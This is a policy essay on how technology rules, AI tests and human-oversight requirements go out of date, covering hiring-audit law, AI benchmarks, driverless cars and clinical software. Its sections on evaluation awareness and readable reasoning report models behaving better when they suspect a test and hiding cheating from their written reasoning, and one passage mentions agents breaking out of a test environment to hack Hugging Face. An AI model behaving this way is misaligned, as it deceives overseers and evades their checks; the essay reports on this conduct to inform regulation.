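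A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail for companies that sign it. They must evaluate their models for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists possible methods, such as question sets, simulations and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Developers choose among them and generally must also bring in independent evaluators. Until Europe has harmonised standards for these models, following the code is the simplest way to show compliance.

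California's SB 53 prescribes even less. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and must summarise their assessments in a report on each new model. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* describes this approach as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. A company could legally choose a weak test, but it would have to disclose that choice publicly.

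### New York City's formula for hiring software

New York City took the opposite approach. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city also wrote the arithmetic into its rules, in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

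impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

In the notice's worked example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 percent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent. White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that has published a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

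The same example shows how easily the formula can mislead. It mentions 250 further applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51. If it advanced them all, Black applicants would be the most selected group and the ratio for white applicants would be 0.79. Both assumptions are extreme, but the published ratio of 0.84 doesn't show how much the missing data could change the result.

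For tools that give a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview. An auditor can follow the rule without checking the top of the ranking, where the employer chooses whom to interview.

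For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. Nobody can say how many of the rest broke the law, because the law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same product, yet only one might need an audit. Publishing a poor result could also invite a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation.

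Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in all. Of these, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83 percent were missing some applicants' race or sex. And 54 percent reported a ratio above 1, which the city's one-line formula makes impossible, because no group can have a higher rate than the highest. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to count when choosing the comparison group. Some audits that used test data instead of data from real applicants relied on randomly generated scores.

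The city caught little of this. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. City staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of them never reached the right department.

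Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to look for offenders beyond the complaints it receives. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells the bias audits the law requires, so it has an interest in stronger enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

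Local Law 144 has not frozen any hiring software, since it excludes no product. Its effect on auditing is more worrying. Auditors may go beyond the law's minimum by examining age or disability, or by looking at the top of the ranking, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly all of them reported only the required categories. Power plants met their rule in the same way, with scrubbers that removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide. The law's formula may also become outdated, because it needs a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no decision, and a newer system that interviews applicants and writes a summary for the recruiter may not produce one.

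### How long an AI test lasts

Hiring audits at least measure the share of each group that gets through, which stays meaningful. Tests of what an AI model can do become outdated much faster. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts a model into small puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, although *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed a special test setup.

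The test setup greatly affects the score. A model takes a test through a harness, the software that presents each problem, passes back the model's answers and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress its notes as they grew long. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's.

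*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's. The official score is better for comparing models, because each takes the test under the same conditions. OpenAI's is a better guide to what a customer could make the model do, which is usually what a safety regulator needs to know. A law that required "a score on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the harness would have required almost nothing. If the law had specified the official harness in March, the required score would have understated the danger by September.

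Measures built to last longer have also had problems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. By March 2026 the best models were completing nearly every task METR had. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

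Changing the tasks also changes the result. When METR updated its task set in January, its horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5, though the models had not changed (METR 2026). If a statute had imposed duties at a horizon of, say, four hours, a routine improvement to the test could have moved a model across that threshold.

A set of test tasks can run out within a year. Suppose its hardest tasks take a person 32 hours, the best model manages four-hour tasks, and the time horizon doubles every four months, a little slower than the pace METR has measured since 2024. The model reaches 32 hours after three doublings, so the test lasts a year. Adding tasks that take a person 128 hours extends its life by only eight months, and someone has to write those tasks and pay people to attempt them. The estimate is rough because equal multiples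 of task length are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR itself drew attention to the problem in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Reinforcement learning and automatic testing both work best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Some of METR's new tasks need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.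 Grading this kind of work takes experts, so a regulator could not simply rerun the test for every new model.

Europe took over eight years to replace its driving cycle. That delay might be tolerable for cars, but an AI time horizon that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold in two years.

### When the model recognises the test

A test that is still hard can also fail if a model recognises that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be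 a test about 83 times in 100. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Models were better at spotting tests that involved tool use than chat-only tests.

A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, found evidence that this happens. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the share of tests in which it did so fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers varied how strongly it believed this, it misbehaved less when it suspected a test than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model suspected it was being tested.

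This resembles the Volkswagen case, but nobody programmed o3 to detect tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the emissions test and switched off the pollution controls afterwards. The developers of o3 trained it on huge amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and then rewarded it for doing well on tasks that often resembled tests. Volkswagen's software also did the same thing every time, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. The American authorities could prove Volkswagen's fraud by finding the code. A language model has no equivalent code, so a law that banned "defeat devices" in AI would be very hard to enforce.

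The closer comparison is with the many carmakers that legally tuned their cars to the European test cycle. Like AI developers, they had strong incentives to do well on a known test, and the official results became less informative to buyers each year. For both cars and AI models, a good result may not predict behaviour outside the test.

A mandated test makes this worse if its content is public and fixed. Developers can train on it, deliberately or because copies end up in the training data, and models can more easily recognise a familiar format. The remedy that worked for cars was measuring them in ordinary use. For AI, that would mean checking what models do after release and using tests that outsiders keep secret and make as realistic as possible. Checking models after release raises the same privacy problem as monitoring inference, and secret tests are harder for the public to verify.

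### A rule that depends on readable reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out whether it behaves well only when tested. Many current models write out steps before they answer, and in those steps researchers found o3's suggestions that it was being tested. Legislators might reasonably want to require such checks. The European code already mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure.

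But models write out their reasoning because developers currently build them to pass information between steps as text, and developers could change that. Korbak and colleagues (2025), researchers from several leading laboratories, called written reasoning a fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Hao and colleagues (2024) at Meta had already trained a small model to pass along its internal numbers instead of text, and no person can read those numbers directly. If developers switched to that approach because it proved cheaper or more capable, inspectors required by law to read the text would have no written reasoning to examine.

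A model's written reasoning can also stay readable but stop being informative. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted it 25 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about cheating often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A law that fined developers for alarming passages in a model's reasoning could therefore destroy the evidence it relied on.

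A law requiring readable reasoning outright would be a design standard, and it would exclude models that reason in another form. It would freeze a design if those models could be overseen equally well in other ways. Nobody has shown that they could, so the exclusion might be justified, as was the nitrogen oxide limit that excluded Chrysler's lean-burn engine. If researchers later learned to read a model's internal numbers reliably, the reason for the rule would be gone. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring developers to show how they would detect hidden misbehaviour, and accepting written reasoning as one way to do it.

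### Common tests or the state of the art

The strongest argument for naming a test is that people need a common one to compare results. Without one official driving cycle, the ICCT would have had no common figure to compare with fuel use on the road, and the growing gap would have been much harder to show. Tietge and colleagues, who did more than most to expose the test's failings, still consider a controlled laboratory important for comparing cars. ARC Prize could show how much OpenAI's harness helped only because it ran every model on its own harness. If each developer picks its own tests under SB 53, the public may learn only that every company passed the tests it chose.

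A rule that requires the state of the art, like Article 55, does not need amending each time a test stops being informative, and a developer that keeps using a saturated benchmark no longer complies. But someone has to decide what the state of the art is. Developers often know more about that than officials do, and will tend to favour methods that suit them. New York City's staff missed most of the problems in audits that needed only division, and they would have struggled far more to judge whether a company's evaluation of cyberattack skills was up to date.

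Regulatory uncertainty hurts honest companies too. The FDA, for example, approved medical devices faster once it had published clear guidance on applications. But AI may become 64 times more capable in two years, much faster than a heart valve improves, so guidance that stays accurate for a decade in medicine might last a few months for AI.

On balance, the evidence favours making the state of the art the legal duty for frontier models, alongside common tests that a technical body can replace quickly. Naming a test in the statute itself would be a mistake. Local Law 144 and ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that legislators can safely be specific about what developers must disclose. After hundreds of hours of searching for audits, Gerchick and colleagues recommended a central public archive, a standard machine-readable format, a version number for each tool and the dates of the data, none of which depend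 on how a tool works. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to disclose which version the developer tested, with what harness, how much computation it allowed and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. This would have made the difference between Astra's 62.7 and 99.9 percent clear to any reader, and the requirement would still make sense once ARC-AGI-3 is no longer used.

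## Can a human-in-the-loop requirement outlast its purpose?

A rule that a person must approve or supervise a machine can outlast its purpose if the person is there to prevent mistakes, because the machine may improve until the person mostly adds mistakes. Rules for cars and clinical software already show early signs of this. A rule meant to ensure that people make certain decisions, such as whether to use military force, does not become outdated in the same way. But people often supervise machines badly, so either kind of rule can fail well before machines improve that much.

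### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many countries' traffic laws, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. No car could drive itself when governments agreed to the treaty, so the requirement did not exclude any car that existed then.

Governments have since amended the treaty twice to accommodate automation. According to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, the first change took effect in March 2016. It allowed systems that take over driving tasks if they met United Nations vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off.

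The second amendment dealt with cars that have no driver at all. *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2020), submitted by eight governments, kept the driver article and added another. Under the new article, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system that meets the country's own rules is in control. This applies only within that country, so no country has to admit driverless cars because its neighbour does. A UN forum adopted the amendment in September 2020, and it entered into force on July 14, 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, a Dutch treaty record.

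The UK government (2021) called the change "merely clarificatory" because it thought the treaty already left enough room for automated vehicles, so the driver rule had never excluded them. On a stricter reading the rule did exclude them, but governments corrected it within 22 months of agreeing on the new wording.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving and amended about 90 older regulations so that they still apply to vehicles without driver controls. The rules no longer require a human driver in these vehicles, but manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human.

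### Brake pedals in American law

American federal standards regulate the vehicle and leave the licensing of drivers to the states, so they never required a driver as such. Morrison, the head of NHTSA, explained in *Road Rules* that a driverless car may use public roads if it meets every standard that applies to it. But engineers had written the tests for cars operated by a person. In the brake test, for example, a technician presses the pedal with a set force. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that the standards for lighting, windshield wipers and gear shifts also refer to where the driver sits or specify manual controls. The lighting standard, No. 108, once required the sealed beam.

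NHTSA knew about the brake problem by February 2016, when it told Google, which was developing a car without a steering wheel or pedals, that the agency could treat the software as the "driver" under some standards. But it could not interpret away a requirement that a foot control operate the brakes. In June 2026 it proposed dropping that requirement for cars that no human will ever drive, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Those cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but the agency would test them differently. The proposal would replace a design standard with a performance standard, which makes it a good model for repairing such rules.

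The amendment was still only a proposal in December 2026. IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reported that NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards and that Morrison expected final rules before long. The amendment lag, counted from the letter to Google, is already more than ten years. NHTSA spent much of that time, from 2017 to late 2025, reviewing 81 standards. The standards on protecting passengers in a crash changed sooner, when the U.S. Department of Transportation issued a final rule in 2022 that adapted them to cars without manual controls.

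Companies meanwhile depended on exemptions. From 2016 through 2024 NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, little more than one vehicle per project. The exemption programme excluded American-built vehicles until 2025. That August NHTSA (2025) gave the first exemption for American-built vehicles to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose cars have four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel.

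A commercial exemption followed in July 2026, when NHTSA (2026) excused Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years. NHTSA reasoned that full compliance would keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The agency can widen or update the permitted operations as the technology matures. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that Amazon hoped eventually to build 10,000 a year, so the cap could restrict its plans.

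On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Instead of asking for an exemption, Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, and one question is how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A rule that assumes a person is present can therefore become unclear as well as restrictive when that person is gone, which favours companies willing to interpret it boldly.

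The pedal requirement meets the conditions for a frozen design, but has probably done so only for the last few years. In 2016 nobody had a driverless car ready to sell in large numbers, so the alternative that the rule excluded was not yet viable. By July 2026 the regulator had accepted that a driverless car was viable.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, mostly avoided the problem by putting its self-driving system in cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals. Its record is the best evidence on whether a car still needs a human driver.

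Waymo itself produced the most favourable figures. In September 2026 it said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, a number Waymo estimated using a method it chose. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported larger gaps for pedestrians and cyclists but cautioned that the result depends on the method.

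In a separate comparison covering about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but a threefold difference found by an outside body is harder to dismiss, and it makes a permanent requirement for a human driver hard to defend on safety grounds.

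Neither study compared Waymo's software alone with the same software under the attentive human supervisor that a human-in-the-loop rule would require. Companies have also kept people in a different role. Zoox, for example, told NHTSA that remote assistants would monitor its cars.

Removing the driver also removes the person whose competence states checked with a driving test. Morrison acknowledged that no federal standard measures how well an automated system drives. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned rule that would lead to objective, repeatable tests, and NHTSA is funding a three-year project to develop them. Until the tests exist, NHTSA relies on crash reports and its power to order recalls. Dropping the pedal requirement before the tests are ready is reasonable only because NHTSA already has these powers.

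### A doctor who can check the reasoning

Congress used a human role differently in medicine, as a condition for avoiding review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from FDA's device rules if it uses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, to give recommendations to a health professional. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

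That last condition shapes what developers build. A company that wants to avoid FDA review has good reason to display the guideline and patient data behind each suggestion, and to stay out of emergency care, where nobody has time to check them. It also has reason to prefer software that follows written guidelines over a neural network that predicts better but cannot show the basis for its predictions. The law allows the neural network but requires it to go through device review.

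In its September 2022 guidance, FDA treated software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment as a regulated device, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Developers therefore had a reason to make a program list other treatments even when it found only one sensible option. In its revised guidance of January 2026, FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The statute did not change, so the clinician must still be able to check the basis for the recommendation.

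It is unclear whether the "basis" of a language model's recommendation means the model's internal process or the evidence for the advice. A model can write a fluent explanation of any recommendation, but Anthropic's experiment with hints in test questions showed that such explanations can leave out what led to the answer. No clinician can review the internal process, but a clinician can open a cited guideline and see whether it supports the treatment, however the model arrived at it. Reading "basis" as the evidence is therefore more practical and would let the condition survive a change of technology.

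### What European law requires

The European Union has two general rules on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

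A company might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". European data-protection authorities have said that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

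Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit and policing. The developer must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

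Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, and the amount of oversight can vary with the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive the second check in policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

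Most of Article 14 can therefore accommodate changes in technology. Its weak point is the assumption that a trained person who knows about automation bias can resist it.

### How well people supervise machines

Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement can make things worse by giving officials an excuse to adopt flawed software. He suggested requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

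The broadest measurement comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

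The average combines two opposite results that matter more for the law. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The experiments are dated, since most tested systems much weaker than today's, but the split explains how a human-in-the-loop rule goes out of date. As AI improves, tasks move from the first group to the second, and the person who used to correct the machine starts making its answers worse.

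Later work with language models supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with ordinary references scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary references. The result shows that doctors failed to use advice that would have helped them. It does not show that GPT-4 was the better doctor, because written cases leave out examining a patient and deciding which facts matter.

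Human reviewers also accept advice that makes their judgments worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 45 percent for the most experienced. Training may not solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who got language model advice with deliberate errors in half the cases were 73 percent accurate, against 85 percent for those who got sound advice.

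Supervisors can also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a law that relies on a doctor to catch the machine's mistakes becomes less effective the longer the doctor works with the machine.

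A Swedish trial of breast screening had a much better result. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on about 106,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported group, the software rated each scan's risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest scans while one read the rest. Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in this group, with 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the saving in work is clear. Radiologists still made the decisions, and the software helped by directing their attention to the scans that most needed it.

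These studies measure average performance on fairly ordinary cases, so they would miss the value a supervisor may have in a rare disaster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping people in some roles, but the evidence on automation bias suggests that a person who has approved many good results is poorly prepared for a bad one.

### Approving 119,700 steps

Supervision gets harder when one person is responsible for many machines. CNN (October 2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported on a search of DNA databases that Anthropic said about 950 of its AI agents had carried out in 21 hours. Suppose a law had required a person to approve one step by each agent every ten minutes:

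950 agents × 21 hours × 6 approvals an hour = 119,700 approvals

At one minute each, that is 1,995 hours of work, enough to keep 95 people clicking without a break for the whole 21 hours. A minute is also very little time to understand what an agent is doing, so most approvals would mean nothing.

Anthropic said in March 2026 that people approved 93 percent of the permission requests from its coding agent. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but a person who almost always says yes will probably read less carefully. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and they interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns,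 compared with 5 percent for new users.

A law could allow the same change. The figures below are invented, except for the number of steps. They assume that one step in 200 is hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company.

| What people do | Steps they see | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 119,700 | 1 minute | 1,995 hours |
| Approve only steps that are hard to undo | about 600 | 10 minutes | 100 hours |
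| Check a random 1 percent of steps afterwards | about 1,200 | 5 minutes | 100 hours |

Using the last two methods together takes a tenth of the time, and each reviewed step gets real attention. Sampling works well against a repeated fault. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong, a 1 percent sample has a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the bad steps. But the same sample has only a 1 percent chance of catching a single disastrous step, so severe actions need a limit, set in advance, that blocks them unless a person agrees.

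A stop button complements both, but the supervisor has to press it quickly. At this rate the agents take 95 steps a minute, so if a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and react, the agents will have taken about 475 more steps. Limits can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Approving each step has the advantage that it can stop an action nobody thought to prohibit, but it only works if there are few enough steps for the person to think about each one.

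### Human control as a means and as an end

Whether a human role should lapse when machines improve depends on why the law created it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person may fill, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing a process down and keeping someone employed. It criticizes lawmakers for rarely specifying which they want.

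Error correction is the most common reason for the requirement and the easiest to test. If a system makes fewer mistakes alone than with a supervisor, the requirement causes deaths or wastes money for no benefit. Supporters can reply that tests miss unfamiliar situations, which is a good argument for a trial period but a weak one for a permanent rule. Some supporters also have other aims. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, supported the bill to protect jobs as well as safety. As with the miners of high-sulphur coal, concern for jobs would have kept the rule in place after the safety reason had gone.

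The case for a permanent human role does not depend on accuracy. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and Article 22 of the GDPR descends partly from that law. Computers profile people far better now, but that does not weaken the rule if its purpose is to protect a person's right, when facing the power of the state, to be judged by someone who can listen, give reasons and answer for the result.

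Military force raises the same issue more sharply. A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. If a weapon killed fewer civilians on its own than under a soldier's control, anyone who wanted the soldier there for accuracy should favor removing the soldier. Those who want a person to be accountable, and able to refuse an unlawful order, could still object, but they should say openly that they are accepting more civilian deaths.

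*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this argument to society as a whole. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can withhold their cooperation. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each for a sensible local reason, people lose that influence without anyone deciding to take it away. Regaining it would be difficult because the people who might object would no longer hold the posts. A human-in-the-loop requirement that lapses as soon as a machine does better would lapse in every one of these cases. This is a forecast with little direct evidence so far, but the difficulty of reversing the loss is a reason for caution about roles that carry public power.

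The main objection is that the human in the loop may have no influence to begin with. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its maker, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while the safety operator was watching a television programme on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to recognise the danger properly, and it criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was at fault, but Uber had given one person a task that people do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works.

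This objection applies to nominal roles but not to real ones. If the aim is authority, the legal test should be whether the person has enough time, information and protection to say no, and whether they ever do. An official who has confirmed all 10,000 recommendations may have been right each time, but the record provides no evidence that the official is exercising any authority. If the aim is accuracy, the test is the error rate with and without the person.

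Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight, is meant to protect health and safety as well as fundamental rights. The same text covers a radiologist who checks a scanner's output and an official who checks a recommendation to refuse asylum. Evidence that the software outperforms the human reviewer would be a good reason to change the radiologist's role, but it would not settle whether the official should still decide.

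## How can a rule be kept open to revision, and at what cost?

Governments have tried to keep rules open to revision by letting a regulator or technical body change them, by giving them expiry dates, and by writing only the goal into law and leaving the details for later. These methods make revision possible, but officials often don't use them, and those who do may weaken the rule instead of updating it.

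### How long American rules take

Estimates of how long an American agency takes to write or change a rule differ, largely because researchers start counting at different points. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counts from when the agency begins work. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) counts from when the agency publishes its proposal.

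| Rules | Clock starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 significant rules issued 2006–2008 (GAO) | Agency begins work | About 4 years on average, ranging from about 1 to nearly 14 |
| Workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 (GAO) | Agency begins work | More than 7 years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years |
| Interior Department rules, 1950–1975 (Yackee and Yackee) | Agency publishes proposal | About 90% within one year |
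| Interior Department rules, 1976–1990 (Yackee and Yackee) | Agency publishes proposal | About 65% within one year and 90% within two |

If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, as Nesov guessed in 2026, a compute threshold that was right when officials started work on an AI rule would be 81 times too high when the rule took effect four years later.

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from the law professor Thomas McGarity, who argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that Congress, the White House and the courts had added so many procedures, analyses and reviews to rulemaking that agencies were looking for ways to avoid it. Courts play a large part in this account because a company that dislikes a rule can sue and argue that the agency ignored an important objection, so the agency tries to answer every objection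 in advance. McGarity estimated that the Federal Trade Commission needed one to two years to turn a proposal into a rule in the 1960s, whereas an average rule might later take five.

Yackee and Yackee tested the argument on about 2,800 proposals that the Interior Department published from 1950 to 1990, comparing the years before and after 1976, by which time the extra procedures had supposedly taken hold. Rules took longer in the later period, but the department issued over 50 percent more of them each year and completed 88 percent of its proposals, compared with 89 percent earlier. Only 17 rules took five years or more. Part of the extra time went into better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, and some early ones had dismissed the public's comments in a single sentence.

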